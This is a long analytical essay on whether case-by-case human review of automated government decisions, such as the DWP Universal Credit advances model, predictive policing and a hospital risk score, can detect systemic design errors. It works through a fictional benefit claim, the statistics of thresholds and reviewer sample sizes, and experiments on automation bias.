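# Automated government decisions and the limits of case-by-case human review

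## How automated systems enter government decisions, and where humans check them

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make, or help officials make, decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, whose visa application gets a closer look, and whom the police investigate. Much of this is administrative adjudication, in which a public body decides a person's entitlement, status or liability outside an ordinary court trial. Many laws allow the use of software on the understanding that a person will check the result, and European data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone.

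Agencies have little choice but to decide cases in bulk because they receive so many. The British scheme under which European residents could stay after Brexit had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023 (Palmiotto, *When Is a Decision Automated?*, 2024). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that runs most British benefits, paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP once required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. It now checks only some claimants, whom software helps select. In its fairness assessment of that software, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the ministry argues that demanding evidence from everybody would be inefficient and would add steps for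 all the honest claimants.

Bureaucracies make bulk decisions using standard forms and written criteria, partly for speed and partly to stop officials from treating similar cases differently. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness and machine learning, makes the point about consistency to counter the habit of comparing software with a lone human judge. Software mostly takes over steps in a process that was already partly mechanical.

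### Kinds of system

The oldest automated systems follow fixed rules that programmers write to carry out a policy, such as "if savings exceed the limit, refuse." Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, contrasts these systems, whose programmers control every rule, with machine learning, in which an algorithm builds a mathematical model from data. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* divides learned models into two kinds. Some copy judgments that people used to make informally, such as a teacher's grade for an essay. Others predict an outcome that matters for policy, such as whether a borrower will repay. The two kinds are hard to tell apart when the only record of the outcome is an earlier official's judgment, which is common in fraud detection.

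Systems also differ in how much of a decision they make. Some make the whole decision, though in migration and asylum Palmiotto found full automation only for favourable decisions. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, software issues the authorisation if its checks produce no match, and national officials handle the other applications. Other systems advise an official, for example by giving a judge a defendant's risk score. Many only choose which cases an official will examine, or which official will examine them.

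DWP's advances model belongs to this last group. The ministry says the model involves no automated decision-making, because an official decides every request it flags. But the ministry's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), also mentions requests that are "approved automatically". One process can therefore be manual for some people and automatic for others. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a paper on multi-stage decisions under EU data protection law, raises this complication for any rule that depends on whether "the decision" is automated.

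### One claim, from design to appeal

Suppose an agency offers emergency loans to new benefit claimants, and Ruth, who has just moved into a hostel, applies for one. The agency, Ruth and all figures about them are fictional. DWP's model is the nearest real parallel.

The agency wants to stop fraud, but its databases do not record which past requests were fraudulent. They do record which ones officials refused after a check, so the agency uses refusal after a check as its outcome variable, the quantity the model will predict. Refusal is close to fraud but not identical, because some refused claimants were honest people who could not find a document, and some fraudsters had good documents. DWP publishes little about its own choice of outcome variable beyond saying that it comes from "historic Advances outcome data".

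Next the agency collects its training data, the past records from which the model will learn. It takes 200,000 requests that officials checked, each with the claimant's age, type of address, household, rent and bank details, and the result of the check. It leaves out requests that nobody checked because they have no result. DWP's training data consisted of historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, a news report on findings by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

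Then comes fitting. In a simple version, the model computes for each request a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)),

where the x's are facts about the request and the b's are weights. A program adjusts the weights until the probabilities lie as close as it can get them to the recorded results, and the agency then tries the model on past requests that it had held back. The agency will probably look at calibration: among people with a score of 0.4, do about 40 per cent turn out to have the outcome? A good answer would be reassuring about refusals. It would say less about fraud.

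The agency must now pick a threshold, the score above which it sends a request for investigation. It receives 50,000 requests a month and has the staff to check 1,000, and a threshold of 0.30 flags about that many. The threshold therefore depends on staffing as much as on any view about how much suspicion justifies a delay. If officials refuse 400 of the 1,000, the agency's records will show 600 false positives, people flagged who should not have been. The true number may be higher or lower, because the 400 may include honest people without the right papers and the 600 may include fraudsters with convincing papers. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also stop more honest people.

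Ruth's request scores 0.34. Her hostel address and new bank account both raise the score, and the software places her in the queue. An official opens the file, asks for a tenancy agreement, learns that she has none and refuses the loan. The letter gives her lack of proof of address as the reason and explains how to challenge the decision. It does not mention the model, since the official refused her on the evidence. Ruth asks the agency to reconsider, but it upholds the refusal. She then appeals to a tribunal with a letter from the hostel manager. The tribunal believes her and orders the payment.

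### Three points of human review

The first human check is an official's sign-off before the decision is issued. The official sees the application, the supporting documents and perhaps notes on earlier claims. Some agencies also show the model's score or recommendation, and an official who departs from it makes an override. DWP staff see neither and do not know that the model produced the referral, and the ministry mixes in randomly chosen control cases to guard against bias. This keeps officials from deferring to a score, but it also gives them no basis for judging the model. They refuse few requests relative to the volume of payments. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports, citing a letter from the ministry's top civil servant to MPs, that over three years staff rejected around 7,000 requests the model had rated high-risk.

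A decision gets a second review only if the claimant asks for internal reconsideration or appeals to a tribunal. The new reviewer has the same file, the refusal letter, the agency's written case and anything the claimant adds, which may include her own account in person. The reviewer then decides whether the decision was right on the facts and the law. DWP confirms that claimants can appeal decisions on flagged advances through the usual process and that it has no separate process for the model. A win for Ruth does not change the model's weights or threshold for the next hostel resident. People who were paid after a longer wait have no refusal to appeal, so this reviewer rarely sees their cases. In DWP's system, the median extra wait is one day.

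Judicial review is the third point at which humans check decisions. A court considers whether the public body acted lawfully, and does not ordinarily decide the claim afresh. Williams compares the court to a referee who steps in if the authority went beyond its powers, followed an unfair procedure, left out a relevant consideration or reached an unreasonable or disproportionate result. The judge normally has the decision, the policy behind it and written evidence from officials and sometimes experts. This material can allow the court to examine the automated system itself. In *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to facial recognition by South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal held that the force had not satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The force did not know what data the software had been trained on, and the supplier withheld the details as commercially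 sensitive.

A public body that does not understand its software cannot fully explain the software's decisions, even if a court orders it to. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes a federal case about software that Arkansas used to set the hours of home care for disabled people. State officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. They had missed errors that the claimants' side found, and often lacked the expertise to find them.

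### Case errors and design errors

A case error is a mistake confined to one file. If a clerk enters Ruth's monthly income as £2,100 when her payslip shows £1,200, the official or the tribunal can compare the two and correct the figure. Individual review, in which a human checks one decision on one person's file, works well for this kind of mistake.

A design error is a fault in the data, target, rule, model or threshold that systematically affects many decisions. Suppose that, in the years the training data covers, officials repeatedly refused hostel residents because hostels do not issue tenancy agreements. The model learns that a hostel address predicts refusal, which is true in those records. It then sends many honest hostel residents for investigation, and officials who ask for a tenancy agreement refuse many of them. Those refusals may become training data for the next version. The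 official handling Ruth's case sees an unproven address and a rule that requires proof, but nothing in the file shows that the agency has been refusing people like her for years.

In its 2025 assessment, DWP found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while officials rejected the two groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. For some age groups, the model made more referrals and a smaller share of them proved correct. DWP reported minimal concerns about discrimination and did not call these differences a design error. It kept the model running and promised to retrain it. An official could have handled every request properly without noticing the pattern, which analysts found by comparing groups across a year of requests. But the analysts counted a referral as correct if the official refused payment, so a mistake that officials made consistently would look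 like good performance by the model.

Fixed rules can contain design errors too. Calo and Citron recount that a Colorado benefits system ended Medicaid health cover for breast cancer patients because programmers had built in income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Faulty predefined calculations were also behind the benefit scandals in Michigan and Australia. Written guidance for officials can contain similar errors. Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who look after someone with a disability, with a limit on what they may earn, and the UK government accepts that its guidance on averaging irregular earnings misstated the law. An official who followed the guidance exactly could therefore get the answer wrong. A reviewer who checked a single file against the statute could in principle have spotted the error, but the guidance stood from April 2015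 to September 2025, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2026). A reassessment of past cases with £75 million of funding began in April 2026.

A design error is sometimes visible in an individual case. The Arkansas software cut an amputee's care because the form recorded "no foot problems", and anyone who met the man or read his notes could see the result was absurd. Other design errors may, for statistical reasons, leave no trace in one person's file. The question is whether a person who checks one case at a time can detect errors that come from the training data, the outcome a model predicts or the model's design, and if not, what else could catch them.

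Reformers have proposed three kinds of remedy. Procedural remedies give the affected person rights to notice, reasons, a hearing, human intervention or appeal. In systemic litigation, a court judges how a whole system works, in a case brought on behalf of a group of people or in the public interest. Front-end reform requires an agency or its supplier to justify, test or audit a system before anyone uses it, and to keep testing it while it is in use.

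## Theory: which design errors can be seen in a single file

The argument that individual review misses design errors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A design error is a pattern across many decisions. The complaint that a model wrongly singles out hostel residents is a claim about how often it flags them, and how often those flags are mistaken, compared with other claimants.
2. A reviewer has one file and one output.
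3. The file does not contain the comparison cases: the other people the model flagged, the people it left alone, and the truth about both.
4. So the reviewer cannot establish from the file that the pattern exists.

A reviewer can still correct a single result, as the tribunal did for Ruth, and can still suspect that the system has a fault. But she cannot tell from one file whether a model is bad or is a good one that has made an ordinary mistake, because any model that predicts under uncertainty will sometimes flag honest people. Suppose she knows that 60 per cent of flags on most claimants are false, and wonders whether the rate for group B is also 60 per cent or as high as 75. Finding that one flag on a member of group B was false is only 1.25 times as likely if the rate is 75 per cent as if it is 60 (0.75 / 0.60). If she started at even odds, she should now put the probability of the higher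 rate at about 56 per cent.

Premise 3 carries most of the weight, and whether it holds depends on the fault.

### Training data that follow the investigators

Officials record the offences they find, and they find more where they look more. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested how this affects software that predicts where crime will happen. To measure drug offending without relying on police data, they built a simulated population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California. They then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs. Estimated use was fairly even, apart from differences in population density, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas elsewhere.

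Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American supplier of predictive policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Police who followed it would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent officers, assuming that officers who spend longer in a place find more crime there. When they fed the extra records back in, the predictions concentrated more and more on the places the algorithm had already picked.

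A simple example shows how this happens. Two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records start at 60 offences in the east and 40 in the west. Each day officers patrol the district with more records, find one offence and record it. After 100 days the east has 160 records and the west 40, so the east's share has risen from 60 to 80 per cent with no change in crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

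A judge who opened any of those 100 new files would find a real offence, correctly recorded. The evidence of a fault is the offences in the west that no officer saw, which do not appear in any file.

Critics object that the Oakland study is a simulation. The Markup (2021), an American news site, points out that it did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. That is a fair defence of the software in comparison with human analysts, but it does not show that the records are sound, since analysts have often worked from the same records. Lum answered other objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group that hosted her work. One objection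 was that people do not always take drugs at home, where the study had placed them. She replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession. Her better reply is that the feedback loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates, only on the assumption that extra patrols produce extra records, although the 20 per cent figure is a guess.

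### Outcomes nobody recorded

Benefit agencies have a similar problem, because they learn whether a claim was wrongful only if somebody investigates it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on stand-in outcomes in decision software, lists it separately from the mistake of choosing a poor outcome to predict.

Suppose 5 per cent of claims are wrongful, both among hostel residents and among everyone else. Officials have checked 40 per cent of the hostel residents' claims and 10 per cent of the others, and every check is accurate. If the agency treats unchecked claims as honest, its records show a wrongful rate of 2 per cent for hostel residents (0.40 × 0.05) and 0.5 per cent for the rest. A model trained on these records will rate hostel residents as four times as risky.

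Ruth's agency leaves out the unchecked claims instead. This avoids counting them as honest, but the model then estimates the wrongful rate only among people whom officials chose to check. If officials checked hostel residents at random, the records show the true 5 per cent. If they checked other claimants only on a strong suspicion, for reasons the database does not hold, the records might show 20 per cent, and the model will overestimate those claimants' risk. The bias can therefore run in either direction. An agency can find out which by checking some claims at random, but not by studying the existing files more carefully.

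*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses an American health survey that asked people whether a doctor had diagnosed them with diabetes and measured their blood sugar regardless of their answer. Many people with diabetes had no diagnosis, so models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk. A model that corrected for poor access to health care predicted better. Read alone, an undiagnosed patient's record looks like that of a healthy person. The blood tests revealed the difference, but benefit agencies rarely have an equivalent.

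### Predicting cost when the aim is to find need

American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

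Choosing patients for a programme is not quite administrative adjudication, but the study is unusually informative about outcome variables because the researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. They tested calibration by race. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, a score that is unbiased in this sense satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

so that patients with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. With cost as Y, the equation approximately held. With health as Y, it failed. At the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent.

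The gap arises because Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and a correct prediction of cost understated their need. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12 per cent more ($8,442 against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. According to NIHCM, an American health policy foundation, the researchers measured the effect on selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients receiving extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

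This software had human reviewers. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received background data and considered whether the programme would help. These doctors were better placed than the official who handled Ruth's claim, because a medical chart contains direct evidence of need. A doctor can see that her patient is very ill and recommend enrolment, but she cannot see from that chart that White patients with the same score tend to have one fewer chronic condition. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect undertreatment. The hospital also did not refer patients below the 55th percentile to their doctors, though some of them would have needed help and scored low because of the same bias.

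The original evidence came from one product at one hospital. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers. It also worked with the researchers on a new outcome variable that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. This reduction is good evidence that the choice of outcome was the main cause of the bias.

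Later papers report further complications in the same data. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reports that cost misclassifies need at different rates for patients inside and outside the programme, so the size of the error may depend on whom the programme has already helped. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) finds that when developers can train a model only on a stand-in for health, such as cost, leaving out some predictors can make the model both fairer and more accurate about health. A reviewer would find this hard to guess from a single file, because more information usually looks like an improvement.

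Large samples do not help if the analyst uses the wrong measure. Comparing predicted with actual costs for every patient would have shown that the model worked. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would therefore have approved cost as a measure. Even when the analyst measures health, averages can hide the fault. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the scores in a public synthetic version of the data into predictions of chronic illness and found no detectable error overall. When they grouped similar patients, they found that the score predicted too little illness for roughly the sickest third of patient-years and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, where the score understated illness to different degrees for Black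 and White patients.

Public agencies must also choose which outcome to predict. Some child-welfare scores, for example, predict a later action by the agency because nobody records harm to children directly.

### Where to put the threshold

A model with good data and a sensible outcome variable can still do harm because of where the agency sets the threshold. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 claims, 5 per cent are wrongful. At the agency's threshold, the model flags 80 per cent of the wrongful claims and 10 per cent of the honest ones.

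| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest claims | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The model flags 80 per cent of wrongful claims, which Williams calls its sensitivity. About 30 per cent of its flags are right, which Williams calls its precision. Most of the people it flags are honest because there are 19 times as many honest claims as wrongful ones.

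Precision also changes with the amount of fraud, even if the model stays the same. If p is the share of claims that are wrongful, s the share of those the model flags, and f the share of honest claims it flags, then

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With p at 1 per cent instead of 5, the model produces 80 true flags and 990 false ones, and precision drops from about 30 per cent to about 7 per cent. An official could receive an identical flagged file in either situation.

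If the agency raised the threshold so that the model flagged 60 per cent of wrongful claims and 3 per cent of honest ones, there would be 300 true flags and 285 false ones. The lower threshold catches 100 more wrongful claims and stops 665 more honest people. Whether it is better depends on the size of the claims, the length of the delay and what the delay does to people with no money. An official who clears an honest claimant has found a false positive, but both thresholds produce false positives, so the file doesn't show whether the agency chose the wrong one.

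### How many files would be enough

Officials see more than one file in a career, so the argument needs to address how many files would be enough to reveal a design error. Suppose a reviewer has handled 200 flags, 160 on people in group A and 40 on people in group B. Sixty per cent of the group A flags were false, as were 75 per cent of the group B flags. The example generously assumes that she discovered the truth in every case and remembers each person's group.

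The gap is 15 percentage points. Chance alone produces gaps of some size, and the standard error measures how large they typically are:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 160 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.079, or 7.9 points.

Her gap is therefore about 1.9 standard errors, just below the 1.96 researchers conventionally require. If the true rates are 60 and 75 per cent, a reviewer with 200 flags has about an even chance of reaching that threshold. She would need roughly 430 flags in the same proportions to have a four-in-five chance. An agency with 20,000 flags and the same rates would find a gap of about 19 standard errors, which leaves no real doubt that the rates differ.

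Most of the variance comes from the smaller group, group B, whose 40 cases contribute three times as much as the 160 from group A. Modenesi and colleagues test for a difference between groups only when each group has at least 100 cases in the set of similar people they are examining. This reviewer has 40 cases from group B in total.

Real reviewers miss some false flags. Suppose a reviewer recognises only half of them and takes the rest for true ones. The apparent rates fall to 30 and 37.5 per cent, and the gap shrinks to about 0.9 standard errors. Worse, her mistakes may follow the same pattern as the model's. If she recognises 80 per cent of the false flags in group A but only 64 per cent in group B, perhaps because people in group B find it harder to produce documents, she will record 48 per cent false flags in both groups. The gap will be missing from the records, and reviewing 20,000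 cases of the same sort would not reveal it. Equal refusal rates, like those DWP found for UK and non-UK nationals, are therefore less reassuring than they appear.

The reviewer does not see the unflagged cases either. In the 10,000-claim example, these include the 100 wrongful claims that the model missed, so she cannot calculate its sensitivity. She also cannot tell whether the model flags one group too readily. A fifth of the claims flagged to her came from group B. If group B made a fifth of all claims, the model flags both groups equally often, but if it made a twentieth, the model flags its claims nearly five times as often as group A's.

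South Wales Police ran into both problems in *Bridges*. As Williams recounts, an officer reviewed 290 alerts from the facial recognition system and saw no bias by sex or ethnicity. Of the 188 alerts on men, 66 per cent were false, against 82 per cent of the 102 alerts on women. If the alerts had been independent, that gap would be about 3.2 standard errors. But a number of the false alerts on women were mainly matches to two people on the watchlist whom the software matched unusually often, so the calculation overstates the evidence. The officer had almost nothing to compare on ethnicity, because all but about five of the alerts concerned people classed as white north European. The force had deleted the data on everyone who passed the cameras without an alert. That protected their privacy, but the Court of Appeal held that assessing bias required those data.

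### Faults that one file does reveal

So far the argument has concerned statistical faults. Other design errors are visible in every file they affect, and for these premise 3 is false or irrelevant. To detect such an error, a reviewer needs the output and a standard that shows it is wrong. If the standard is a statute or a payslip, she may have both. Australia's income averaging, for example, spread a person's annual earnings evenly across the year, which could contradict the fortnightly payslips in that person's file.

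When a program applies a fixed rule, a reviewer can tell from one file that other people are affected. If the program applies an income limit that the law does not contain, it will apply that limit to everyone with the same facts. The reviewer does not need a sample of other files, as long as they know that the result came from the program and not from a colleague's mistake. The argument's conclusion is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover all design errors.

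Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, makes a similar distinction in a simulation of SNAP, the American food benefit. A hypothetical AI tool compares the documents in a case with the caseworker's entries and calculations, and flags discrepancies for a human to check. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the tool can detect computer programming errors, faulty mass changes and wrongly applied policy from the case record, but not a job that the applicant never disclosed, and acknowledges that these are assumptions about broad types of error. The tool also judges each case by the state's written instructions to caseworkers, so it would approve a result that followed mistaken instructions, such as the guidance on Carer's Allowance.

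A reviewer would learn little from reading a learned model's formula. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code. But she could run the model again with one fact changed. Suppose the hostel address has a weight of 0.9 in the formula that scored Ruth at 0.34. Without it, her score falls to about 0.17, below the threshold of 0.30. The reviewer now knows that the address put Ruth in the queue, which the official did not know, but she cannot tell whether it should have. If hostel residents did commit more fraud, a sound model might give the address a similar weight, and she would need data on other residents to find out.

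### Knowledge from outside the file

Reviewers also bring knowledge that the model lacks. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. This was a case error, which one conscientious person found and corrected by looking into the result.

The same kind of knowledge can sometimes expose a design error. An official who once worked in a hostel knows that hostels do not issue tenancy agreements. When she sees a hostel resident refused for lacking one, she understands why and can infer that other residents are affected, without seeing 430 files. I think this is the best objection to the argument, and it is a reason to want reviewers with practical experience of claimants' lives.

 

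Her insight lets her form a hypothesis about the refusals, but she can't tell from it how many people are affected or how much the model contributed. She can connect the refusals to the model only if she knows that the agency trained it on past refusals. Someone must also act on what she reports.

### Pooling what reviewers see

A hundred reviewers with 200 flags each have 20,000 in total, enough to establish the gap between groups A and B beyond doubt. To pool their findings, an agency has to record each person's group, reliably find out the truth in each case, and include some people the model did not flag. This is an audit that uses the reviewers as its source of data. It is a good use of reviewers, but no single reviewer could do it from her own files.

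Appeals are a poor substitute for such records. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* points out that people with more money and knowledge are more likely to appeal, so appeals may not be a representative sample of the errors. An agency that counted successful appeals might conclude that its model worked best for the people least able to appeal.

Modenesi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a gap between groups can arise in pooled figures. The model may be wrong about everyone in a certain situation, such as people with new bank accounts, and one group may contain more of them. Or it may treat members of the two groups differently even when they are alike in everything that predicts the outcome. The two problems need different repairs, but a simple comparison of group averages cannot tell them apart. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases*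 (2016) also warns that a simple statistical check can overlook discrimination against one person, so individual cases still need attention.

### Correction rates that nobody measured

Even where a file does reveal the fault, a reviewer may miss it. Simulations of human review often account for this by assuming a success rate. In Chohlas-Wood's main simulation, a reviewer who checks a correctly flagged error has an 80 per cent chance of correcting it. A reviewer who searches one part of a case without a flag, such as earned income, has a 50 per cent chance of finding and correcting every error there. Chohlas-Wood varies these rates to test whether the conclusions hold, and says that performance may differ in practice.

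Those assumptions are reasonable for the study's purpose, which is to compare the cost of two ways to use staff time. They would mislead as evidence about design errors, because the simulation also treats each success as independent. Suppose a programming fault affects 1,000 files. With independent checks and an 80 per cent success rate, reviewers would correct about 800 of them, and the agency would almost certainly notice the fault. But if the files lack the fact that would expose the fault, or if every reviewer has had the same mistaken training, the checks will tend to fail together, and all 1,000 errors could go uncorrected.

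## Controlled experiments: do reviewers catch wrong outputs?

Researchers can use experiments to measure the correction rates they have to assume in simulations. They choose which outputs will be wrong, randomly assign participants to different conditions, and count how often participants accept the errors. The results depend heavily on the kind of error planted. Showing a reviewer one bad match tests whether she can spot a case error. Testing her on a design error takes more work, because the fault has to appear in many outputs or in the model's training data.

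Psychologists began this work decades ago with automated aids for pilots and doctors. They found automation bias, in which people follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed these experiments together with 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system gave no alert. An official makes an error of omission when she never opens an unflagged claim, so an experiment that shows her only flagged claims can't measure such errors. Automation bias also persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system.

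### A wrong match between two faces

Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. Agencies often ask a person to confirm the match. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, tested how well untrained people do this. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and picked out pairs of different people whom an algorithm would wrongly match. Each of 801 volunteers then judged 12 pairs chosen with one of the algorithms, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

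The false matches came in three grades of difficulty, based on the algorithm's false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly labels a match. The algorithm would accept the easiest pairs at a setting that allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but not at one in 10,000. It would still accept the hardest at one in 100,000. Volunteers wrongly answered "same person" for 8.5 per cent of the easiest false matches and 21 per cent of the hardest. They recognised only 67 per cent of the true matches.

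Somebody who answers "different" to nearly everything will catch most false matches, so the researchers also calculated a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true matches that people accept, F is the share of false matches that they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. With H at 0.67 and F at 0.085, d′ is 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81. For the hardest pairs it fell to 1.24. A strict setting removes the false matches that look least alike, so those that remain are the ones people find hardest.

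A strict setting still leaves the agency with fewer errors overall, though it should expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of the false matches. Among 10 million comparisons of different people, a loose setting with a false match rate of one in 10,000 gives 1,000 false matches, and a strict setting with a rate of one in 100,000 gives 100. If reviewers wrongly accepted 10 per cent of the first group and 21 per cent of the second, 100 false matches would survive review at the loose setting and 21 at the strict one.

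The 67 per cent accuracy on true matches matters just as much. Suppose an algorithm declares 100 matches, of which 90 are right. Reviewers who performed like these volunteers on the hardest pairs would reject about eight of the ten false matches but also about 30 of the true ones, so most of their overrides would be mistakes. The experiment may exaggerate this problem, since the researchers chose the true matches with the lowest scores and showed three times as many false matches as true ones, which may have encouraged people to answer "different".

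The researchers deliberately withheld the algorithm's verdict from volunteers to measure how well people compare faces without outside influence. An official at work usually knows that the software has declared a match, because she is shown the pair for that reason. She may defer to the software and accept more false matches, though she may also recognise more true ones. The experiment therefore shows that untrained people can see many of these errors, but not that they would contradict the software about them. In police work, where wrongful arrests have followed false matches, protecting the suspect depends on the reviewer contradicting the software when it is wrong.

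The study made the task harder than usual by using the highest-scoring false matches within each grade, and the researchers expect trained examiners to do better than the volunteers. Other conditions made the task easier, since the photographs were clear and well lit and most volunteers finished within ten minutes, with no queue of cases waiting. The sample of faces was also small, and after allowing for repeats, the result for the hardest grade rests on only nine different pairs.

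A false match is a case error, and the reviewer can see both photographs. But the study also found a difference between algorithm designs. The four algorithms had comparable accuracy, yet the published sensitivity figures imply that volunteers accepted about 29 per cent of one algorithm's hardest false matches and about 17 per cent of another's. An agency that chose the first would get less protection from its reviewers. Each volunteer saw pairs from only one algorithm, so none could have discovered this difference. The researchers found it by comparing groups of about 200 people.

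### A score that contradicts the written evidence

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments in which participants had both an output and a reason to doubt it. Participants acted as board members of a secondary school and decided which of three new teachers would lose her job. Ordinary citizens were suitable participants because members of the public sit on such boards in the Netherlands. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score out of ten that predicted her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

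Half the participants learned that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The researchers then counted how many people dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
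| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants about equally often. The small differences in the first two studies could easily be chance, and pooling the samples did not change the result, although the studies could have missed an effect smaller than about five percentage points. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias in their studies.

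The experiment used a narrower definition of automation bias than usual. It tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gives the same message. About one citizen in nine still followed the algorithm's score against the written evidence, which might count as automation bias under a broader definition. The experiment also did not establish that the score was wrong. If the algorithm was 95 per cent accurate, as stated, a participant who trusted its score over a colleague's impressions was not obviously making a mistake.

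The researchers also made the conflict easy to see. They printed the evaluation beside the score in a table of three people and asked participants to choose among the three. An official reviewing a benefit claim, by contrast, may have to request the contrary evidence, wait for it and read it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their results also differ from those in aviation because pilots had used reliable equipment for years and learned to trust it, whereas the Dutch participants had little experience of such scores. The researchers expect that deference could grow as officials use systems that usually work.

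### Advice that matches a stereotype

Even if people don't defer to software in general, they may follow its advice more often when it matches a stereotype or prior belief, a pattern called selective adherence. An unbiased model could then lead to unequal decisions, because officials would correct its mistakes about some groups but not others.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in their second study by changing the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name, and others saw El Amrani, a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher based on the score and 8.6 per cent dismissed the Dutch one.

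This is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, so they used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.042. The ordinary two-sided value is 0.083, above the conventional limit of 0.05. Among participants who had read the task properly, the rates were 9.5 and 7 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. Most of the gap came from participants who thought that consultants had written the scores. They dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 12.9 per cent of the time and the Dutch teacher 6.2 per cent. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The study was too small to show that the two sources really differed, but it does not support the fear that an algorithm makes selective adherence worse.

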